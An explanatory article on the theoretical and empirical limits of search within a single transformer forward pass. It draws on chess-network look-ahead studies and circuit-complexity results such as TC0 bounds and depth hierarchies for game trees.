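# How Much Search a Fixed-Depth Transformer Can Perform in One Forward Pass

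## What depth, search and look-ahead mean for a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that sends its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence to produce an output, such as the next word of a text or a move in a game. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard problems, which limits how many sequential steps a pass can perform. Complexity theorists and researchers who study the internals of trained networks have asked how much search fits within that limit. Search roughly means working through possible future states to choose the present move.

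*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White wins only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The line is three plies long, where a ply is one move by one player. The paper studies the network from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine. The network outputs the knight move after one pass through its 15 layers, without a separate program to try out moves. Used this way, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

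There is little reason to assume that such a network, with its fifteen layers, could have calculated exactly one ply per layer. A single ply may take several layers, since the network has to work out where the pieces can go and what the resulting position is worth. But the layers need not deal with the plies in order, because each layer processes thousands of numbers at once and could work on a late part of the line before work begun in an earlier layer on the first moves is complete. The network may also have calculated no plies at all, if training left it with a rule that happens to recommend the knight move.

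### One forward pass, layer by layer

The input to a transformer is a row of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word; in Leela's network, each of the 64 squares of the board is a token. The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (768 in the version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied). This gives one vector per position, and each layer updates all the vectors at the same time.

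Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the standard transformer layer, which has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j for position i is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the keys. The softmax function converts the scores for position i into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplied by one more matrix. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices; Leela has 24 per layer. The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both parts add their output to the existing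 vector, so old information can survive when new information is added.

After the last layer, a chess network has to convert 64 vectors, one per square, into a move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that derives two new vectors from each square, one for the square as a starting point and one for it as a destination. The score for moving a piece from one square to another is the dot product of the first square's starting vector and the second square's destination vector. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores in one step.

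The depth of a transformer is its number of layers. Its width is how much a layer can hold and process in parallel, measured here as the size of the vectors times the number of positions. For this Leela network, that is 768 × 64, or 49,152 numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta instead define width as the product of vector size, number of heads and number of bits, without the positions. Precision is the number of bits for each number inside the network. To average evenly over n positions, attention needs weights of 1/n. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues point out in their survey of the theory, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that with a fixed number of bits those weights round to zero once the input is long enough. A common assumption in proofs is therefore that precision grows with the logarithm of n.

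Each layer reads only what the layer below it has produced, so layer 4 cannot use anything that layer 9 computes in the same pass. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that this puts a hard cap on the number of serial steps behind a single prediction. It also notes that layers do not share weights, so if an algorithm needs the same subroutine five times in succession, such as evaluating a position, training has to produce that subroutine five times, in different layers.

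Language models generate text from left to right and have a further restriction, a mask inside attention that lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) illustrates how a path of computation can then go up through the layers or rightward along the text. Leela's network has no such mask, so any square can pass information to any other, but still only upward through the layers. A language model gets around the limit on depth by writing out intermediate tokens, a chain of thought, because each written token re-enters the network at the bottom.

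### Three kinds of look-ahead

A search-free policy is a network that picks a move in one forward pass, with no search program around it. Leela normally runs with Monte Carlo tree search, a program that applies the network to many future positions and plays the move it has explored most, so it is not search-free in normal use. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a borderline case, a 16-layer transformer that reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. Its policy runs one pass for every legal move, about 30 on an average board, and plays the move with the highest predicted value. These passes can all run in parallel, and the only serial work they add is the comparison at the end, so for questions about depth the difference from a single pass is small.

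Look-ahead means computing information about future states and using it to choose the present move. How hard that is depends on who controls the future states. Take a game with two plies and four endings:

| First move | Second move | Result for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | win |
| A | D | loss |
| B | E | draw |
| B | F | draw |

Suppose that every state has only one continuation, with A following the start and C following A. Finding the state after two plies is then path following, which means looking up the successor of the start and then the successor of A. There are no choices to make, and the only difficulty is that each lookup seems to need the result of the previous one.

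If the first player makes both moves instead, the question becomes whether any sequence of moves leads to a win, which is a reachability problem. The answer is yes because A followed by C wins, regardless of the other three endings.

If an opponent makes the second move, the look-ahead is adversarial, and the best first move changes to B. The opponent can answer A with D and win, while both replies to B lead to a draw. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the start is worth max(min(1, −1), min(0, 0)) = 0. Ordinary chess programs use this minimax rule, which alternates one's own best choice with the opponent's best reply. A single promising line proves little, because every reply must be checked. With 30 legal moves per position, there are already 27,000 lines of three plies. The knight puzzle needs less search because Black's reply is forced, so once the knight move is under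 consideration, the rest is close to path following.

It therefore matters whether a network follows one line or compares several. Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead along a single line and say they did not test for comparison between lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the same engine's policy network also considers alternatives. NicholasKees and janus describe the usual examples of search as processes that generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to narrow the candidates. They also warn that the candidates need not be moves. A strong human player often works with threats that any good plan has to answer, and a network could do something similar, in which case nobody would find a tree of positions inside it.

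Both kinds of calculation differ from applying a stored rule. A player who has seen many attacks might give up a knight near the enemy king, with a rook ready to swing to the edge of the board, without working out the mate, and so play the same move as someone who had calculated it. Ruoss and colleagues can rule out memory of whole positions as the explanation for their largest model's play, because it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and only 1.33% of the puzzle boards occurred in its training data. It may still have used general rules about patterns. Its target values also came from Stockfish, a conventional engine that searched for 50 milliseconds on each move, for a total of about 8,864 days of computing. The model learned from the results of that search during training, so it may find a good move with little look-ahead during the forward pass, which makes playing strength on its own a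 poor measure of look-ahead depth.

### Circuits as a measure of serial steps

The amount of work in a layer depends on the design, so theorists use circuits instead. A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires without loops, where each gate computes a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, of the bits that reach it. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that with one processor per gate, a circuit of depth d would finish in time proportional to d. Depth therefore counts the steps that must happen in sequence, while allowing any amount of parallel work.

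Circuit size also needs a limit, because a lookup table with the correct answer for every possible input can compute any function at a depth of about n, the length of the input, but with a number of gates that grows exponentially. The circuit classes in the table below allow only polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The depth needed also depends on the number of inputs per gate. A gate with unlimited inputs can combine a million bits in one step, whereas two-input gates need 20 levels because each level can at most halve the number of values left.

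| Class | What it contains | Example problem | Strictly larger than the class above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Do the brackets in a string balance, given a fixed limit on nesting? | – |
| TC0 | AC0 plus majority gates, which can count | Are more than half of the bits 1? | Yes, with proof |
| NC1 | Logarithmic depth; gates with two inputs | Is a given formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs true? | Believed, no proof |
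| NL | Logarithmic memory for a machine that may guess | Is there a route from one point to another along one-way links? | Believed, no proof |
| P | Polynomial time on an ordinary computer | Can a given grammar produce a given string? | Believed, no proof |

Reachability is the example problem for NL. A machine can solve it with very little memory by storing only the number of its current point and guessing the next link. Path following needs no guessing because each point has only one successor, so it is in the class L (logarithmic memory without guessing), which lies between NC1 and NL.

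The classes are nested in the order the table lists them, but only the step from AC0 to TC0 is known to be strict, because no AC0 circuit can compute majority. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P is still an open question. This matters for transformers because theorists have proved that a forward pass with logarithmic precision stays within TC0. A claim that no such transformer can solve some problem in NC1, NL or P usually rests on the belief that TC0 is smaller than that class, and a proof that the two are equal could overturn it.

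A second caution is that the classes describe what happens as inputs grow without end, while a chessboard always has 64 squares. Strobl and colleagues observe that fixing a maximum input length removes many of the distinctions between classes. The classes can therefore indicate which kinds of search are hard for a shallow parallel computation, but no theorem about TC0 gives the number of plies a 15-layer network can search on a 64-square board.

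### What weights could do, what training finds, what a network does

Strobl and colleagues distinguish expressivity, which is what a transformer could compute under some setting of its weights, from trainability, which is whether training finds such a setting. Their survey illustrates the difference with PARITY, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights with which a transformer solves PARITY, but when other researchers trained transformers on strings of 2 to 50 bits, the models failed to learn it. The construction shows that the depth is sufficient, but not whether gradient descent, the usual training method, will find weights that work.

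If a proof shows that no setting of the weights can solve a problem at a given depth, no training method will solve it at that depth. A failed training run is much weaker evidence of such a limit, since the cause may be the data, the optimiser or the size of the model. But one trained network that demonstrably performs look-ahead proves that the architecture can do it and that training can produce it, at least for the positions tested.

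The move a trained network outputs does not always show what it computed for that input. The network may reach a correct move by applying a stored rule without looking ahead, or it may calculate correctly and still output a wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but its final output is a different one. To learn how far ahead a network computes, researchers therefore have to examine and alter its internal vectors as well as score its moves.

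## Proofs that one forward pass is a shallow circuit

Each proof that a forward pass stays within TC0 starts from a transformer with a fixed number of layers and constructs, for every input length n, a circuit with the same output. If these circuits have constant depth and polynomially many gates, the transformer cannot solve any problem that such circuits cannot solve. The proofs differ mainly in how they model attention and how many bits they allow for each number.

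### From hard attention to softmax

The earliest bounds replaced softmax with hard attention, in which each position reads only the position with the highest score. According to Strobl and colleagues, Hahn showed in 2020 that such a transformer cannot decide PARITY, or whether a string of brackets is balanced when nesting has no limit. He adapted a method complexity theorists had developed for AC0 circuits, in which most of the input bits are fixed at random. Since one 0 determines the output of an AND gate, and one 1 that of an OR gate, a shallow circuit soon stops depending on the remaining bits, whereas parity still depends on all of them. Hao, Angluin and Frank extended the result in 2022, showing that every problem a hard-attention transformer can solve is in AC0.

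Hard attention cannot take an average, so it cannot count, but the attention in real transformers can do both. In 2022, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith therefore studied saturated attention, which divides its weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. If every position ties, it averages over the whole input, which is enough to tell whether more than half of the bits are 1. This puts saturated attention beyond AC0, but Merrill et al. proved that it stays within TC0.

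*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) then extended the result to softmax and almost any other attention function, provided every number in the network has at most about log n bits. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) allows polynomially many bits. For saturated attention without layer normalisation (a rescaling step that most transformers include), its proof needs no rounding.

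### How a circuit reproduces one layer

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof is easier to follow. Suppose the vector at each position fits in c log n bits, where c is a constant and the logarithm has base 2. A function of that many bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can store it as a table. The first level of the circuit has NOT gates that negate the input bits, the second has an AND gate for each possible input, and the third has an OR gate for each output bit, connected to the AND gates for the inputs that make that bit 1. The circuit has three levels and polynomially many gates whatever the function is, so the proof works for any feed-forward network that turns a short string of bits into another short string.

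Sums over the whole input need a different circuit. Attention adds up contributions from n positions, and a table for a function of n log n bits would have more than exponentially many rows. Threshold gates solve this problem. To count the 1s among n bits, the circuit uses one gate for each number k, which outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1. The count is exactly k when the gate for k outputs 1 and the gate for k + 1 outputs 0, and another table converts k to binary. To add n longer numbers, the circuit counts each column of digits and combines the counts, which takes more levels, though still a constant number. Write d⊕ for the depth of the circuit that adds n numbers. One layer then needs the following steps:

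| Step | What the circuit computes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The exponential of the score, for every pair of positions i and j | 3 |
| Normalising | Zᵢ, the sum of those exponentials over all j | d⊕ |
| Weighting | The exponential divided by Zᵢ, times the value vector of j | 3 |
| Averaging | The sum of the weighted vectors over all j | d⊕ |
| Feed-forward | The new vector at i, from the averages and the old vector | 3 |

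The circuit processes all pairs of positions and all attention heads in parallel, which requires more gates but no extra levels. Turning the tokens into vectors takes 3 levels and each layer adds 9 + 2d⊕, so L layers take 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)L. A 15-layer network therefore takes 138 + 30d⊕ levels for any input length. TC0 allows any constant depth, so membership in it does not distinguish a transformer with two layers from one with two hundred.

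Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the shallowness to each layer processing all positions at once, which also makes transformers efficient to train. They speculate that any architecture that parallelises equally well will have similar limits.

Chiang's numbers have polynomially many bits, which would make lookup tables too large, so his circuits do the arithmetic directly. Earlier work had supplied constant-depth threshold circuits for adding n numbers, multiplying n numbers and dividing one number by another. For the exponential, he writes x as k·log 2 + r, where log here is the natural logarithm, k is a whole number and r lies between 0 and log 2. Then exp x = 2^k · exp r. The factor 2^k only shifts the binary point, and the series 1 + r + r²/2! + r³/3! + … gives exp r. Each power of r is a product of copies of r, so a constant-depth circuit can compute it, and all the terms can be computed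 in parallel. O(p) terms are enough for p bits of accuracy. A similar series gives the square root in layer normalisation.

Summing floating-point numbers takes extra care because their sizes can differ enormously. Chiang sorts the numbers into groups of similar size and adds each group exactly. The groups are so far apart in size that the largest group total determines the answer, and the next largest affects only the direction of rounding.

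These circuits can be stacked, so a constant number of layers gives a circuit of constant depth. For saturated attention without rounding, each layer can make the numbers up to n times longer, but with a fixed number of layers their length remains polynomial in n.

Chiang concedes that this much precision is far beyond practical use, but his result answers the objection that the limit in the earlier proof might come only from rounding to log n bits. It also covers softmax computed with real numbers, provided the output that separates yes from no stays at least 2^(-p(n)) away from zero for some polynomial p.

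### Precision changes the class, width does not

Computers use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, to store each number in a network. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models this with numbers that have a constant number of bits. The network rounds after every addition and replaces any sum that is too large with the largest number available. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, a transformer of constant depth can solve only problems in AC0.

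Suppose numbers can only range from −7 to 7, and attention adds a hundred 1s followed by fifty −1s, rounding after each addition. The running total rises to 7 and stays there until the −1s begin, then falls to −7 and stays there. The true total is 50, so even the sign is wrong. A circuit that adds exactly and rounds only at the end must compute the true total, which requires counting and therefore threshold gates.

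Rounding after each step also prevents the total from tracking parity. If one running total is at least as large as another, adding the same number to both and rounding cannot reverse their order. Repeating the same number, or the same block of numbers, therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing, whereas a parity counter would have to alternate forever. Automata without such cycles can solve only the problems called star-free, all of which are in AC0.

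Whether AC0 or TC0 better describes a real network depends on the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model that reads 2,048 tokens. Numbering them all takes 11 bits, so 16-bit arithmetic is still precise enough. An experiment also favours TC0 at moderate lengths. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers to decide whether most of the bits in a string are 1, which no AC0 circuit can do for all lengths. The models learned the task and also solved it on strings longer than those in training.

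Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that using larger vectors at each position, up to a polynomial in the input length n, does not make up for low precision. They studied constant-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens appended to the input. They required each vector to have at least about log n bits in total, since fewer could not tell n positions apart. With a constant number of bits per number, these transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0. When the number of bits per number grows at least as fast as log n, they solve exactly those in TC0. Both results hold for softmax and saturated attention. Without filler tokens, the two classes are still upper limits, but the transformers may not be able to solve everything in them.

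Wider vectors store more intermediate results, but the transformer still takes only a constant number of weighted averages. Precision matters because a number with log n bits can hold a count as high as n, while numbers with fewer bits each reach their maximum early, however many there are. A network with vectors of constant size and log n bits per number can therefore solve more problems than one with enormous vectors and a constant number of bits per number. Precision beyond log n bits does not help. Svete and colleagues add that only the numbers computed during the pass need the growing precision, so storing the weights more coarsely, as many deployed models do, does not reduce the range of problems the network can solve.

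So widening a fixed-depth transformer will not let it perform look-ahead outside TC0. A wider network may still do better on inputs of a given size, because it has room for larger tables.

### What uniformity adds

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so every input length needs its own circuit. If the circuits for different lengths need not resemble each other, a family of circuits can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered, and the answer for any input of length n is yes if program n eventually stops and no otherwise. A family of circuits can solve this problem because each circuit can have the correct answer for its length built in. The bound that Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved in 2022 used a version of TC0 that includes such families, so it could not be compared directly with classes such as L and P, which contain only problems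 that some algorithm solves.

Uniformity excludes these cases by requiring one simple program that produces the circuit for any n. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a program with about log n bits of memory can print their circuit. The program adds unused gates so that all sub-circuits of one kind have the same size, which lets it calculate any gate's number without storing what it has already printed. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) proves the matching result for saturated attention. Chiang's circuits meet a stricter condition, under which a program must answer any question about an individual gate in about log n steps.

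The stricter condition makes the class smaller, so theorists can prove more about which problems lie outside it. Allender showed in 1999 that this strictly uniform TC0 does not contain the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Together with Chiang's theorem, this proves, without relying on any conjecture, that no transformer of the kind he covers can compute the permanent for matrices of every size. The permanent is an extreme case, though, because it is complete for #P, a class containing counting problems believed to be much harder than anything in P.

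### What follows if TC0 is smaller than NC1

For easier problems, the argument depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. A problem is complete for NC1 if it belongs to NC1 and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 contained one such problem, it would contain all of NC1, and the two classes would be equal. So if they differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and at most polynomially many bits per number cannot solve any NC1-complete problem correctly on all inputs. It must fail at infinitely many input lengths, because a circuit family could store the correct answers for any finite number of them. The theorem does not show at what length errors begin or how common they are.

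Chiang's example is a formula without variables, such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). Transformers can be constructed to check whether the brackets in such a formula match, but deciding whether the formula is true is an NC1-complete problem. A game tree whose endings are all wins or losses is a formula of this kind. Strobl and colleagues give another NC1-complete problem, deciding whether a long series of rearrangements of five objects returns them to their original order.

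Showing that a harder problem is out of reach takes a weaker assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of deciding whether a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a string of symbols (possibly empty), can produce a given string. When the grammar is part of the input, this problem is complete for P, so one forward pass cannot solve it if TC0 differs from P. That could be true even if TC0 and NC1 were equal. Running several passes in parallel does not help, because a majority vote over polynomially many short runs is itself a threshold computation and stays within TC0, as *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) points out.

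Complexity theorists are far from proving that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Svete and colleagues note that it is not even known whether a larger polynomial number of gates lets TC0 circuits solve more problems. It does for non-uniform AC0, but the method that works there fails on threshold gates. When half the inputs of a majority gate are fixed at random, the fixed 0s and 1s nearly cancel, and the gate still behaves much like a majority gate on the other half.

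*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of basic concepts carries upward through a tree of prerequisites. A proof that this problem lies outside uniform TC0 would show that fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision cannot solve it in one forward pass, but the paper leaves open whether general TC0 circuits can solve it.

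TC0 is an upper bound, so a problem's membership in it leaves open whether any transformer can solve that problem. Even where suitable weights exist, as they do for PARITY, training may not find them. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with trained models and found that predictions of difficulty held up much better than predictions of ease.

### A lower bound without a conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoid the unproven conjectures by using the mask in language models, which stops each position from reading later ones. Their task is a form of path following in which every step has its own table of successors. The input contains a starting value i₀, functions z₁ to z_L written out as tables, and extra values w₁ to w_(L−1). The answer is i_L, where

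i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1)).

Suppose L = 2 and a text lists the mayors of many cities by year, then the home cities of many people, then the name Anna and the year 1990. The model has to name the mayor of Anna's city in 1990. Three layers are enough. In layer 1, the name's position looks up Anna's city. In layer 2, the year's position copies the city, and in layer 3 it looks up the mayor for that city and year.

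Two layers can do this if the vectors are large enough. In layer 1, the position of the year could collect every city's 1990 mayor, while the position of the name finds the city. In layer 2, the position of the year could pick out the right mayor. But its vector would have to hold an entry for every city on the list.

Chen and colleagues prove that some large cost of this kind is unavoidable. Let H be the number of attention heads, d the size of each head's vectors, p the number of bits per number and n the number of tokens. A masked transformer with L layers cannot solve the task for L functions if

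H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

The theorem holds for every constant L, and even when L grows with n, up to roughly log log n. With L + 1 layers, a transformer needs only a constant number of heads, vectors whose size is a power of log n, and numbers of about log n bits. Removing one layer therefore raises the necessary size from a power of log n to a power of n. Earlier unconditional results of this kind covered only single-layer transformers.

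The proof treats the forward pass as a communication game. Each player holds one piece of the text, and each layer is one round. In each round, a player sends questions to the players holding earlier pieces and gets back answers of at most 2Hdp bits for each token the asking player holds. The players with earlier pieces never keep what later players tell them, just as the vectors for the list of mayors cannot contain Anna's city.

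The longest table comes first in the text and each later piece is much shorter, so the later players can learn only a small part of the earlier tables. The extra values w come at the end. Without them, a player in the middle could combine two tables in advance and save a round.

The proof then goes through the rounds one at a time. After each round, it identifies a large set of possible early tables that have all produced exactly the same messages to the later players, for every later input in a second large set. After L rounds, the last player has received identical messages for all the remaining versions of the longest table, so it must give the same answer for each. That answer can be correct for all of them only if they agree on every entry the question could be about. The remaining set contains more tables than can agree on that many entries, so the answer is wrong for at least one of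 them.

The theorem's limits on H·d·p are far below the values in any real network. With a million tokens, the limit is n^(1/256), or about 1.06, for L = 2 and about 2.4 for L = 1. The theorem establishes that depth and width cannot replace each other efficiently as inputs grow, but it does not show that any existing language model must fail on any existing input.

The theorem also does not apply to Leela's chess network, which has no mask. When every position can read every other, about log L layers are enough for the same task. Chen and colleagues show that a comparable lower bound for unmasked transformers would imply new lower bounds for threshold circuits, a kind of result that complexity theorists have long been unable to prove.

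## Which search problems a shallow circuit can solve

The difficulty of a search problem depends on who chooses the moves and on how the input describes the game. If the input lists every possible line of play, much of the searching has already been done, whereas almost all of it remains when the input is a single chess position. The table below orders six standard problems by complexity class, and each problem is complete for its class. The last class, EXPTIME, contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time.

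| Problem | What the input lists | Complete for | Outside TC0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins this game tree? | Every line of play | NC1 | If TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Does the only path from this point lead to the goal? | Every point and its successor | L | If TC0 ≠ L |
| Does any route lead to the goal? | Every point and link | NL | If TC0 ≠ NL |
| Who wins from this point of a game graph? | Every position and move | P | If TC0 ≠ P |
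| What is the best plan when actions have random results? | Every state, action and probability | P | If TC0 ≠ P |
| Who wins this position on an n × n chessboard? | One position | EXPTIME | Yes, with proof |

### Following a path and reaching a goal

Path following is already too hard for AC0. Any string of bits can be turned into a graph with two rows of points, called even and odd, and one column for each bit. A 0 links each point in its column to the next point in the same row, and a 1 links each point to the next point in the other row. The path that starts in the even row ends in the odd row exactly when the string has an odd number of 1s. A circuit that follows paths of every length can therefore compute parity, which no AC0 circuit can do. A fixed-depth transformer with a constant number of bits per number stays within AC0, so it cannot follow paths of every length either, and this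 limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

A transformer that can count can follow the path in the two-row graph by counting the 1s. With five rows, each column can apply any permutation to five points, and following the path becomes as hard as multiplying those permutations, which is NC1-complete. If TC0 differs from NC1, a fixed-depth transformer can't solve this problem, even though the path has only five possible positions at each step. Without a limit on the number of rows, path following is complete for L.

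Reachability is complete for NL because any NL computation can be represented as a graph. A nondeterministic machine with about log n bits of memory has only polynomially many configurations, meaning combinations of memory contents and reading position. Each configuration is a node in the graph, and each step the machine may take is an edge. The machine accepts exactly when a path leads from the starting configuration to an accepting one, so a circuit for reachability would solve every problem in NL.

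In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) conclude that, under standard conjectures, fixed-depth transformers cannot decide whether two points of a graph are connected. They also conclude that transformers can solve this problem if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

These limits apply only if the number of steps grows with the graph. To find out whether a goal is at most three steps away in a graph with 1,000 points, a circuit can try every pair of intermediate points at once. It needs a million AND gates, each checking three links, and one OR gate to combine them. Giving every point a link to itself covers the shorter routes. For k steps and n points, the circuit needs n^(k−1) AND gates. That is polynomial in n for any fixed k, so looking a fixed number of steps ahead is in AC0, although the circuit grows very quickly as k increases.

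### A game tree written out in full

A game tree that lists every line of play down to a win or a loss is a Boolean formula. When the first player is to move, the position is won if at least one move wins, which is an OR. When the opponent is to move, the position is won for the first player only if every reply still wins, which is an AND. A tree of fixed depth d plies is therefore a circuit with d alternating levels of OR and AND, and it lies in AC0.

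Take three plies with two moves each, and write 1 for an ending that the first player wins and 0 for one that the first player loses. The value of the tree is

((x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄)) OR ((x₅ OR x₆) AND (x₇ OR x₈)).

Suppose x₁, x₆ and x₇ are 1 and the rest are 0. The opponent can answer the first opening move by steering to x₃ and x₄, which are both losses for the first player. The second opening move wins, because the first player then has a winning third move against either reply.

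Draws and numerical scores add little difficulty. A circuit can compute in parallel whether the first player can get at least a draw and whether they can win, each with a tree of ORs and ANDs as before. For scores, it can check in the same way whether the first player can reach each possible threshold.

For a perfect policy, choosing a move is at least as hard as determining the winner. If we add an opening move to any game tree that lets the first player end the game in a draw, a perfect policy chooses a different move exactly when the first player can win the original game.

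Evaluating such a tree is complete for NC1 when the tree's depth is unlimited. It is hard for NC1 because any circuit of logarithmic depth whose gates have two inputs unrolls into a formula of polynomial size. Buss proved in 1987 that the problem is also in NC1, which is less obvious because a tree with n endings can contain a line almost n plies long. The underlying method dates from work by Spira and Brent in the 1970s. The circuit cuts off a subtree that holds between a third and two thirds of the endings. It evaluates that subtree and, in parallel, the rest of the tree twice, once assuming the subtree is a win and once assuming it is a loss. The subtree's value then selects the correct result. Each cut shrinks the problem by a constant factor, so about log n rounds are enough.

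### Fewer levels than plies

If every position has 30 moves, a three-ply game tree has 27,000 endings. A three-level circuit, with one level per ply, can evaluate the tree with 931 gates: 900 OR gates for the last ply, 30 AND gates for the opponent's replies and one OR gate for the first move.

A two-level circuit has to list complete strategies instead. It can use one AND gate for every strategy of the first player, meaning an opening move and an answer to each of the 30 replies. That takes 30³¹, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, gates. Or it can use one OR gate for every way the opponent could plan a reply to each opening move, which takes 30³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁴⁴. Each ending occurs only once in the tree, so no gate in either list is redundant. A circuit with one fewer level therefore needs at least 2 × 10⁴⁴ gates.

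Sipser proved in 1983 that something similar happens at every depth. Håstad soon strengthened the result, as Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015) describe in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits*. Håstad's functions are essentially game trees with d plies, n endings and about n^(1/d) moves in each position. To evaluate such a tree, a circuit with d levels needs only about n gates, but a circuit with d − 1 levels needs exp(n^Ω(1/d)) gates, where the exponent is at least some fixed root of n.

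The proof fixes most of the endings at random, in rounds. Each round simplifies the bottom of a small circuit so much that one of its levels can be removed. Independent random choices would also destroy the game tree, since a single loss decides an AND. The proof therefore coordinates the choices so that each round removes only the tree's bottom ply, leaving a smaller game tree. The circuit has fewer levels than the tree has plies, so it runs out of levels first and then depends on too few of the remaining endings to determine the game's result.

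Rossman and colleagues also merge groups of undecided endings into single variables, a technique they call random projection. This gives them a stronger theorem, which also covers circuits that are right on only some inputs. If a circuit has d − 1 levels and at most 2^(n^(1/(6(d−1)))) gates, it agrees with the tree on at most a fraction 1/2 + n^(−Ω(1/d)) of all inputs, so on random endings it does little better than a coin flip. Plain random fixing has limits even for AC0, according to *Restrictions of Infinite Circuits* (2026). For every d, that paper constructs one function that two levels can compute and another that needs d levels, such that every restriction that makes the first constant also makes the second constant.

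These theorems limit adversarial look-ahead in transformers that use a constant number of bits per number. Li and colleagues show that such transformers are in AC0. If each layer adds at most c levels to the circuit, L layers give about cL levels. For game trees with a fixed number of plies greater than that, Håstad's theorem implies that a polynomial-size transformer will evaluate some trees incorrectly once the number of moves per position is large enough. The number of alternations it can handle in trees of every width is therefore at most proportional to its number of layers. This bound is an inference from combining the results of Li and colleagues with those of Rossman and colleagues, and neither group states it. It holds even if the transformer has different weights for each input length, because the lower bounds for AC0 do not require uniformity.

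The constant c may depend on the number format, so the argument does not give a rate such as one ply per layer. It also applies only to positions with many moves. Four plies with two moves each have only 16 endings, so a table with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows can replace all four alternations. A circuit of polynomial size can use such a table for any subtree with up to about log n endings. A forced reply, like Black's in the knight puzzle, adds no depth to the circuit, because an AND with a single input just outputs that input.

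### Why majority gates undo the argument

Real networks can count over inputs of moderate length, so TC0 is the more relevant class. Fixing inputs at random does not work against majority gates, and the game tree is no longer a good example of a hard function. Allender showed in 1989 that threshold circuits with only three levels can compute every function in AC0 if they are allowed slightly more than polynomially many gates, n^((log n)^k) for some constant k.

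The proof replaces each large OR with a random test that computes the parity of a few random subsets of the inputs. If all inputs are 0, every parity is 0, but if at least one input is 1, each parity has a 50% chance of being 1, so a handful of subsets will probably detect it. The same test works for AND with 0 and 1 swapped. Replacing every gate in the tree this way gives a fairly simple expression that is usually right, and a majority vote over many such expressions is always right. A circuit that can count therefore needs only three levels to handle any fixed number of alternations between AND and OR. This means an AND–OR tree of fixed depth cannot yield an exponential depth hierarchy for threshold circuits like the one for AC0.

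Some other function might, but theorists have not found one. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves a depth hierarchy for ordinary neural networks that approximate real-valued functions. It calls a full hierarchy for threshold circuits a central open goal and reports no known immediate way to extend its own result to them. *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy* (2017) notes that strong lower bounds are missing for circuits with two or three levels, depending on how one defines a threshold gate.

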